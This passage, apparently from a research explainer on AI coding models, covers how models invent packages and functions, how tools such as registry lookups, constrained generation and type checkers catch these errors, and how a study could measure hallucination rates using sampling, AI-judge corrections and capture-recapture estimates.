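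Companies' private code is harder still, because no version of it was in the model's training data. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two libraries that were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. On one, DeepSeek-V3 solved 30% of the problems without documentation and 39% with an exact description of every function it needed. In one failure, a smaller model passed one argument to `ndonnx.where`, although the description listed three. This is a code error, since the function exists. In most of the failures the researchers examined, the model had misused or left out functions that the documentation described.

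Giving a model the documentation did not always stop it from inventing functions either. Zhang and colleagues put the complete documentation of one library in the prompt and asked DeepSeek-V3 to write 200 example problems with solutions. The code in 46% of them had obvious errors when run, often because it called functions that did not exist or misused real ones.

Differences between a Python package's install name and its import name can also cause errors. Programs import Google's Protocol Buffers library as `google.protobuf`, but the package to install is `protobuf`. A model trained on many examples of that import may suggest installing `google-protobuf`, a package hallucination because no package of that name is on PyPI.

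Finally, package names follow conventions that can make invented names look plausible. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B is asked for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. Its response includes the real packages `cffi` and `iris`, but also `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which do not exist on PyPI. Many Python packages start with "py" or include the name of the service they connect to, so both inventions look normal. Such conventions may also explain some of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

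Function names follow similar patterns. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to update 51 pieces of Android code and told them which new function to use. Qwen2.5 32B still invented something in 26 cases and Codestral 22B in 21, mostly in the code around that function. One update used the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist, although `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` does. It also called `setStreamType`, a name from an older part of Android, on an object that has no such method.

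### Blocking invented packages

Unlike most facts, the existence of a package can be checked against a complete list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, use such a list to stop a model from writing a false package name in the first place:

1. Before the model runs, software turns the 706,618 package names on PyPI into an automaton, a kind of map that shows which characters can follow each partial name.
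2. As the model writes, a second program watches for the command `pip install` inside a block of code. It leaves all other text alone.
3. After that command, the software checks every token the model could write next. If adding a token would produce something that no real package name begins with, the software sets that token's probability to zero.
4. The model can end the name with a space or a new line only if the name is complete and on the list.

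The strict mode that eliminated invented fields in Ronacher's runs uses the same idea. Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between 1.8% and 11.6% of responses contained an invented package without it, and none did with it. The table compares PackMonitor with other remedies for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which had the highest rate.

| Remedy | Responses with an invented package | Average time per response |
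|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 2.0 seconds |
| Add relevant package names to the prompt | 10.1% | 2.5 seconds |
| Ask the model to check its own answer | 8.2% | 3.8 seconds |
| Both of these | 8.9% | 5.3 seconds |
| PackMonitor | 0% | 2.2 seconds |

Across the five models, PackMonitor added 0.06 to 0.58 seconds per response and did not change their scores on HumanEval, a standard test of writing short programs. Further training on examples without invented packages was less successful. In a separate test, it cut the share of package names that DeepSeek-Coder invented from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the model's HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

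A thousand responses without a false package name would normally leave open a rate of up to 0.3%, but PackMonitor makes a false name after `pip install` impossible, provided that its package list is right and it recognises the install command. It doesn't cover names elsewhere, such as in import statements or files that list a project's packages, and Liu and colleagues have not tested it in coding agents. Whoever runs the model must install PackMonitor, so users of a closed model depend on the provider to do so.

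The method could also replace an invented package with a real but wrong one. Suppose a model starts to write `google-protobuf`. Many real packages begin with `google-`, so PackMonitor allows those characters. When it blocks the rest, the model cannot go back and write `protobuf`, and has to complete some other real name. The user might then install an unrelated package without seeing an error. Liu and colleagues measured whether the packages existed, but not whether they suited the task.

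A simpler option, which works with any model, is to look up each package name just before installing it. But a package that exists may still be malicious. Churilov found that at least 23 of the names suggested by the five models had previously hosted malware. An attacker could also register a common import name, and Raj and Sahu point out that a malicious package called `cv2` would pass a plain lookup.

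Hillah and colleagues therefore also check when somebody registered a package and whether it names an author. On 100 prompts about obscure or invented libraries, these checks raised ten warnings that a lookup would have missed, all involving two real packages. The researchers do not say that either package is malicious, and their method gives only about a 30% probability that each warning is justified. The method would also miss a trustworthy package that depends on one an attacker has taken over.

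### Checking functions

Checking a function is harder than checking a package, because the list of valid functions depends on the library's version and on the type of object the code is using. Compilers for languages such as Java and Rust can do it because they track these types. Tileria and colleagues built a similar check from Android's official specification. Everything it flagged was a real hallucination, and it caught 73% of the hallucinations from one model and 90% from the other. When GPT-5-mini checked the same code, only 67% of its warnings were correct for the first model and 50% for the second.

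Type checkers such as Mypy and Pyright examine Python code without running it, which is called static analysis. They work out each value's type and compare every call with a description of the library. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that static analysis detected 16% to 70% of all errors and 14% to 85% of invented library features, depending on the model and benchmark.

The researchers also inspected about 200 failures from each benchmark by hand and judged how many a static tool could plausibly catch.

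| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Could plausibly be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The gap between the first two columns shows that a tool can flag a faulty program for something harmless and miss the actual fault. Static tools also cannot detect problems that depend on the data, such as a data column that mixes numbers and text. But the last column probably understates what they could do about invented names, because many of the failures in Odex and BigCodeBench came from unclear tasks.

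Finding an invented feature does not always lead to a repair. When o3-mini tried to fix GPT-4's code using Pyright's report, invented features' share of the errors fell from 8.1% to 2.4% on DS-1000, but only from 36.6% to 34.5% on BigCodeBench. On Odex, the share rose from 13.7% to 16.0%, perhaps because the repairs removed more of the other errors.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also tried to block invented functions during generation, much as PackMonitor blocks invented packages. For Qwen3 8B, the share of responses with an invented feature fell from 6.0% to 4.4% on Odex but rose from 7.6% to 8.2% on BigCodeBench. The share of correct programs fell on all three benchmarks. Their software built its rules from the libraries' documentation, which is often incomplete. It also failed to track objects that the code imported by name, so it missed an invented argument, `punctuation_pattern`, in a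 call to the real class `CountVectorizer`.

Running the code can catch what static analysis misses, but only if the tests reach the faulty line and the fault causes an error. The tianpan.co post *The Library Version Your Coding Agent Remembers Wrong* describes a library that renames a setting and ignores the old name without raising an error. A program that uses the old name starts normally, but the feature the setting should turn on does nothing.

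### What existence checks cannot catch

Each check answers a narrow question, and some hallucinations pass all of them.

| Hallucination | What can catch it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Package that does not exist | A registry lookup or restricted generation | A real package that does something else, or an attacker's package |
| Function or argument that does not exist | A compiler, a type checker or running the code | A real function that does not do what the model claims |
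| False claim about code that works | Comparison with reliable documentation, or a test of that particular claim | Claims that nobody thinks to check |

`pywfm` is on PyPI, so PackMonitor would let a model recommend it for reading oscilloscope files. It would also miss the invented quotation from an Intel manual. Checking for invented names misses ordinary mistakes too. In Tileria and colleagues' results, 15 of Codestral's 36 failed updates contained no invented names, so even a perfect check would have missed those 15.

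In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, more than half of the hallucinations would have remained even if existence checks had removed every one that made the code fail. The share in everyday work could be quite different.

More capable models may reduce the errors that lists can't catch. In that benchmark, larger models did much better on theoretically impossible requests but only slightly better on fictional packages. A provider could therefore eliminate package hallucinations with a lookup without reducing false claims, or reduce false claims with a better model that still invented packages.

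## What would a measurement that settles the question require?

No published study shows how often hallucinations remain in the code that current agents write for ordinary users. Researchers already have the methods to measure this rate, but checking a large, fair sample accurately enough is hard. When hallucinations are rare, even a good checker can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

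### What to count

The study should define code hallucination clearly enough that two people applying the definition separately would usually agree. The perfect-debugger test is a reasonable starting point. The main result could be the share of turns (single requests to an agent) that leave at least one code hallucination in the finished code or in the agent's description of it. Researchers should also count the hallucinations the agent corrected along the way. Otherwise, if that share fell, they couldn't tell whether the models had improved or only the tools around them.

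Studies use different names for these units. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) calls each turn a "session", a word other studies often use for a whole conversation. Microsoft's Copilot data from June 2026 contain about seven turns per conversation, so someone who confused the two could misstate a rate by up to a factor of seven.

Many turns also involve no new code. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that 18.2% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, and 12.6% concerned Git, the system that stores a project's history. The main rate should therefore cover only turns in which the agent wrote or changed code, with a separate rate for false claims in other answers.

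The researchers also have to define "frequent", "rare" and "gone" numerically before they see any data. For a programmer who makes 20 coding requests a day, a surviving hallucination in 1% of turns means about one a week, and in 0.01% of turns about one every two years. The study could call anything above 1% frequent, anything below 0.01% practically gone, and anything in between low but persistent. Other limits would also be reasonable.

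### Where to find a fair sample

The sample should come from complete logs of real work, including work that failed. AgentLogs is the closest public source. It covers GitHub's cloud agents, which work unattended on public projects. Their logs are public, so Richards and colleagues could collect them without asking developers to opt in. AgentLogs contains 635,886 turns from 40,565 projects, dating from May 2025 to September 2026, with the prompts, the commands and their results.

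The collection still isn't a sample of all programming, because it leaves out private projects, agents that run on a developer's own computer, and projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). The Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs, and the model is unknown for 25.3% of turns. The logs also end before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Roughly 11,000 turns, or 1.8%, also appear to have no log, based on the average of 45.6 tool calls per turn with a log. This would hardly matter if the hallucination rate were 20%, but at a rate of 1%, those turns could contain more hallucinations than all the others combined. Researchers would therefore have to report how many logs they couldn't find and try to find out why.

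Researchers should use stratified sampling, dividing the turns into groups by language and by how common the libraries are, then sampling at random within each group. Suppose again that the hallucination rate is 0.1% with popular libraries and 5% with rare ones. If 90% of turns use popular libraries and the rest use rare ones, the overall rate is 0.59%.

If half the sample comes from each group, the study needs only about 44% as many turns as a simple random sample to reach the same precision, because more of the turns come from the group where hallucinations are more common. The researchers must then weight the groups by their true sizes, or they would wrongly report a hallucination rate of 2.55%.

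Researchers need to know whether each name in the sample existed when the model wrote it. Churilov checked this for packages by comparing their creation dates with the time of each response. For functions, researchers would need the exact version of every installed library, ideally in a saved copy of the environment.

Logs of past work can't show how a new model would have done on the same requests. To find out, researchers could restore a public project to its state before a sampled request, then give that request to several models with fixed versions, settings and tools. This works best for the first request in a conversation, because later ones depend on what the original agent did. A newer model may also have seen the finished change in its training data, which could lower its hallucination rate.

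### A plan that nobody can adjust afterwards

A study like this involves dozens of small decisions, such as whether a misspelled package counts as a hallucination and what to do with a turn that timed out. If researchers make these decisions after seeing the results, they can push the measured rate up or down without meaning to. They can avoid this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the definitions, the sample size and the main analysis beforehand.

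Churilov's revised study shows how this can work. Churilov completed the plan before the first check against the live registries. A separate log lists 20 later changes, with the date and reason for each. Churilov made 13 of them before that check, six after it but before seeing any group's results, and one after the analysis, to add a safety check. The plan was in a private repository, so readers have to trust its dates. A public registration service would have avoided that problem.

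Researchers should also keep the raw data and publish a list of corrections, since Churilov's corrections removed a fifth of the invented mentions. In earlier versions of the paper, Churilov attributed Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate partly to its use of extended thinking. Churilov later checked the stored code, found that it had never switched that feature on, and withdrew the explanation in the new version.

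### How many outputs?

To estimate a rate *p* with a 95% margin of error *d*, a study needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent outputs. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000004, or about 9,500.

Comparing two models takes a different formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a study needs about

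*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

outputs from each model. Telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700 per model. The table shows how quickly both numbers grow as the rate falls.

| True rate | Outputs to estimate it to within a fifth of its value | Outputs per model to tell it from half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 900 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 47,000 |
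| 0.01% | 960,000 | 471,000 |

Deciding between the three hypotheses takes fewer outputs than the lower rows suggest, because it doesn't require a precise estimate. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent turns without a hallucination would put the rate below 0.01%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 9,500 would contain nine or ten cases on average, enough to show that hallucinations still occur but are not frequent.

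Clustering raises all these numbers. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, a study that takes 50 turns from each conversation would need about 56,000 turns to match 9,500 independent ones. If it takes five from each, it needs only about 13,300. Researchers should therefore take a few turns from each of many conversations, and draw those conversations from many projects.

### Why a few false alarms ruin a low rate

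Nobody can check thousands of turns perfectly. Let *q* be the share of outputs that a checker flags, and *p* the share that really contain a hallucination. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of real hallucinations that the checker catches, and specificity, Sp, is the share of sound outputs that it correctly passes. The flagged outputs consist of the hallucinations it catches and the sound outputs it wrongly flags, so

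*q* = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *q* = *p*(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and is standard for medical screening tests. The table applies it to a checker with a sensitivity of 0.93 that flagged 2% of outputs.

| Specificity | Corrected hallucination rate |
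|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.2% |
| 0.99 | 1.1% |
| 0.98 | 0% |
| 0.97 | −1.1%, which is impossible |

A change of one percentage point in specificity is enough to reduce the estimated rate to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 0.80 instead of 0.93, the estimate in the second row would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

The AI judge in the impossible-requests benchmark by Dasu and colleagues shows how demanding this is. The judge caught 42 of the 45 responses that people had labelled as hallucinations, and wrongly flagged five of the other 93. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.933 and its specificity 0.946. That is good enough for a benchmark in which about half the responses are hallucinations. If the true rate were 1%, the judge would flag

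0.01 × 0.933 + 0.99 × 0.054 ≈ 6.3%

of outputs, and about 85% of those flags would be false.

The correction doesn't make such an estimate reliable, because five false alarms in 93 responses are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 12%. If 6.3% of outputs were flagged, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 4%. The judge might also do worse in ordinary work. All five false alarms were among the 52 responses that people had labelled as correct answers; the other 41 were refusals. An agent doing ordinary work seldom refuses, so the relevant false-alarm rate may be 5 in 52, or almost 10%. The judge also had a note explaining why each impossible request was impossible, which nobody would have for real work.

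On the other hand, some of the judge's five "false alarms" may have been real hallucinations. Most of the eight disagreements were over functions invented for real packages, and the judge had missed only three of the eight cases, so at least two of the false alarms must have been of this kind. When hallucination rates are low, mistakes in the human labels matter as much as mistakes by the judge.

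### Recent work on correcting AI judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a margin of error to the Rogan–Gladen correction. In large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of outputs the judge checks. People also label a smaller calibration set to measure the judge's accuracy, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of hallucinations and sound outputs in that set. Judging more outputs reduces only the first term. If hallucinations are rare, *p*² is tiny, so the uncertainty comes mostly from the third term, which depends on how many sound outputs people label.

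Suppose the true rate is 1%, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.99, and people label 100 hallucinations and 1,000 sound outputs. Even if the judge then rates an unlimited number of outputs, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points. If people instead labelled 1,100 randomly chosen outputs without the judge, the margin would be 0.6 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when using a judge model is better than relying on human labels alone. The judge helps most when about half of the outputs are faulty. If only 1% are faulty, the condition implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 99%. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. A judge can therefore save work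 on some tasks, but this correction probably won't save work when hallucinations are rare.

The difference estimator, part of a family called prediction-powered inference, uses the human labels differently. It takes the hallucination rate people find in a labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between how often the judge flags that sample and how often it flags all outputs. If people find hallucinations in 1.2% of the sample, and the judge flags 2.2% of the sample but 2.0% of all outputs, the estimate is 1.2% − 0.2% = 1.0%. Lee and colleagues show that this estimate is biased if the labelled sample has an unusual share of faulty outputs, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction isn't, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. That bias shouldn't arise in a study that labels a random part of its own sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also estimates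 the failure rate from a small set labelled by people and a much larger one labelled only by a judge, allowing for the judge's errors.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model's output it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. On these questions, a correction that reused one model's calibration for the other ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

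The same could easily happen with code. Suppose model A hallucinates in 1% of its answers and model B in 0.5%. A judge catches 93% of the hallucinations from both models, but wrongly flags 1% of A's hallucination-free answers and 2% of B's. If researchers correct both models' results using the judge's error rates on A, they get 1.0% for A and 1.6% for B, so the better model looks worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting its score and the difference between models, with margins of error, before trusting any comparison.

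No correction works if the check flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In another set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not use them. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the correction would divide by Se + Sp − 1 = 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case from its analysis of the correction.

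### Let people check every flag

When hallucinations are rare, it is more efficient to use the judge to choose which turns people read. Suppose the judge from the impossible-requests benchmark checks 10,000 independent turns, 100 of which contain a hallucination. It flags about 625, including 93 of the 100. If people check all 625, they remove the false alarms, so nobody needs to know the judge's exact specificity.

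They also check 1,000 random turns from the 9,375 that the judge passed. If they find no hallucinations there, the rule of three puts the rate among the passed turns below 0.3%, or at most 28 cases. The sample would then contain between 93 and 121 hallucinations, and people would have checked 1,625 turns instead of 10,000. That range does not include the usual sampling error.

A program should check whether something exists. On 2,508 agent actions labelled by experts, the checker that Shan and colleagues built was right about 94% of the calls it flagged. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught, was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the best AI judge. The checker took about 1.5 milliseconds per action, and the judge took 18 seconds. The 94% would fall in a sample with fewer hallucinations, so people should still confirm the checker's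 flags.

Two people should label each case separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. Shan and colleagues followed this procedure for the 2024 logs, and the first two labellers chose the same category for 95.6% of the hallucinated calls. Dasu and colleagues also labelled their responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, but then re-examined only the cases where the judge disagreed with them. This can overstate the judge's accuracy, because nobody rechecks the cases that the judge and the labellers both got wrong.

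### Estimating what the reviewers missed

People miss hallucinations too, especially false claims about code that runs. Planting known errors among the real outputs is one way to measure how many they miss. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example from software testing, in which testers have found 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the 219 are 73% of all the real faults, so there were 300 and 81 remain.

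The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Suppose researchers plant 50 invented functions and 50 false claims, and reviewers catch 45 of the functions but only 20 of the claims. The reviewers also find nine invented functions and 16 false claims that the model itself wrote. Dividing each of these counts by the detection rate for its type gives 10 functions and 40 claims, or 50 hallucinations in total. Using the average detection rate of 65% would give only about 38. Researchers must also plant the errors in copies of the code, so that none ends up in the real project.

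The other method compares two reviewers who work independently, and comes from biologists who estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing them. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 hallucinations and the other finds 10, with six in common. The first reviewer has found six of the second reviewer's 10, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all hallucinations, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. In general,

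total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and *m* is the number that both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different hallucinations, so they missed about four.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared several versions of this method in simulated code inspections. The best was Chapman's, which corrects a bias in small samples:

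(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

For the same reviewers, it gives an estimate of 19.4, with a 95% upper limit of about 25. Such estimates matter because reviewers miss many defects. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found only 57% of defects on average.

Both formulas assume that every hallucination is equally easy to find. If the code contains another 20 false claims too subtle for either reviewer to notice, the estimate is still about 20, although the true total is 40. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that with fewer than four reviewers, no version of the method was accurate enough and all substantially underestimated the number of defects. El Emam and Laitenberger are more positive, but they mainly studied how well the method helps a team decide whether to inspect code again. When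 measuring a rate, it is safer to treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum.

AI reviewers are cheaper, but they may miss the same errors as each other. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by the model that had written the pieces together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, though this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Pairs of reviews by the same model also overlapped more than pairs by different models. If two reviewers tend to find the same errors, *m* is too large and the estimated total is too small.

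Few of the planted errors were hallucinations in the sense used here, so the percentages may not apply to hallucinations. Song also excluded one set of reviews after finding signs that it might not be the model's unedited output. Even so, the best pairing missed more than four in ten of the planted errors, which is a good reason to plant errors in any study that relies on AI reviewers.

### What one team can do

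A team of programmers can't measure the rate for everybody, but it can measure its own quite cheaply:

1. Save every agent log automatically, with the exact version of the model and of each installed library.
2. Run a script that looks up each package the agent tries to install, and collects errors about missing modules, functions and files. Somebody then checks whether each missing thing was invented or just not installed.
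3. Each week, pick 20 finished changes at random and have somebody check their packages, functions, comments and explanations. A second person checks some of the same changes independently.
4. Record each hallucination on the day somebody finds it, along with the number of changes checked, including in weeks when nobody finds any.
5. Occasionally plant a few false names and claims in copies of the changes to see whether the script and the reviewers catch them.

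If one review takes ten minutes, the weekly sample takes the first reviewer a little over three hours. After 12 weeks, the team has checked 240 changes. If none contained a hallucination and the reviewers would have caught every one, the upper limit on the hallucination rate is about 1.2%. If three changes contained hallucinations, the estimated rate is also about 1.2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 3.6%.

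These limits are too wide to compare two models, and they apply only to that team's work. But they would answer the team's most important question, and a colleague who says the agent "always" invents functions could cite a number instead. Teams that used the same definitions could also combine their counts.

### Private logs, cost and short-lived models

The largest collections of logs belong to companies, and Microsoft has published only totals from its Copilot data. Users have good reason to want their logs kept private, since the logs can contain passwords and trade secrets. Instead of releasing its logs, a company could run the researchers' published software on them and release only the counts. Outsiders could test the software on public logs first, and an auditor could confirm that the company had run it on a random sample.

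Generating responses costs much less than checking them. Churilov paid about 0.6 cents per response. At ten minutes per turn, one person would need almost 1,600 hours to check 9,500 turns, or about 270 hours to check only the judge's flags and a sample of the rest, which came to 1,625 turns in the example. Having two people label each turn independently would double both figures.

New models also appear faster than studies do. Churilov collected responses in April 2026 and published the corrected rates in November, when programmers already had newer models. A provider can even change the model it offers under a given name during a study, as may have happened with DeepSeek.

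It would probably be better to repeat a small study regularly than to do a large one once. By September 2026, GitHub's cloud agents were handling about 840 turns a day in the projects that AgentLogs covers. If one model handled a quarter of them, it would produce about 6,300 turns a month, more than the 4,700 needed to tell a rate of 0.5% from one of 1% if the turns were independent. But turns from the same project resemble each other and some involve no code, so two or three months might be more realistic. Once the definitions and software were in place, most of the work in each new round would be the human checks.

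### Is one overall rate worth having?

A programmer might object that even a perfectly accurate overall hallucination rate would be useless, because nobody's work matches the average. The evidence for this is strong, since hallucination rates vary so much with the request and the programming language.

For an individual, the objection is right, and the study should publish the rate for each language and type of library. Programmers can then weight the rates to match their own work. At the rates Churilov measured, somebody who uses Claude Haiku 4.5 for JavaScript 80% of the time and Python the rest would expect

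0.8 × 0.69% + 0.2 × 4.15% ≈ 1.4%

of responses to contain an invented package. Even that figure would be rough, since one person's requests may differ from others in the same language.

The overall rate is useful to people who deal with the total number of hallucinations. One week of Microsoft's data included 95.1 million turns. If 0.1% of them left a hallucination behind, there would be about 95,000 that week, but at 0.001% there would be about 950. The difference matters to a company deciding whether every agent should look up packages before installing them, and to a package registry's security staff. It also matters to the argument among programmers, because those who say hallucinations are common or have gone are usually talking about AI coding in general.

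An overall rate needs a label listing the work, models, tools and dates it covers. Without one, a change in the mix of work can look like a change in the models. If Haiku's users moved from an even split between Python and JavaScript to 80% JavaScript, the overall rate would fall from about 2.4% to 1.4% without any improvement in the model.
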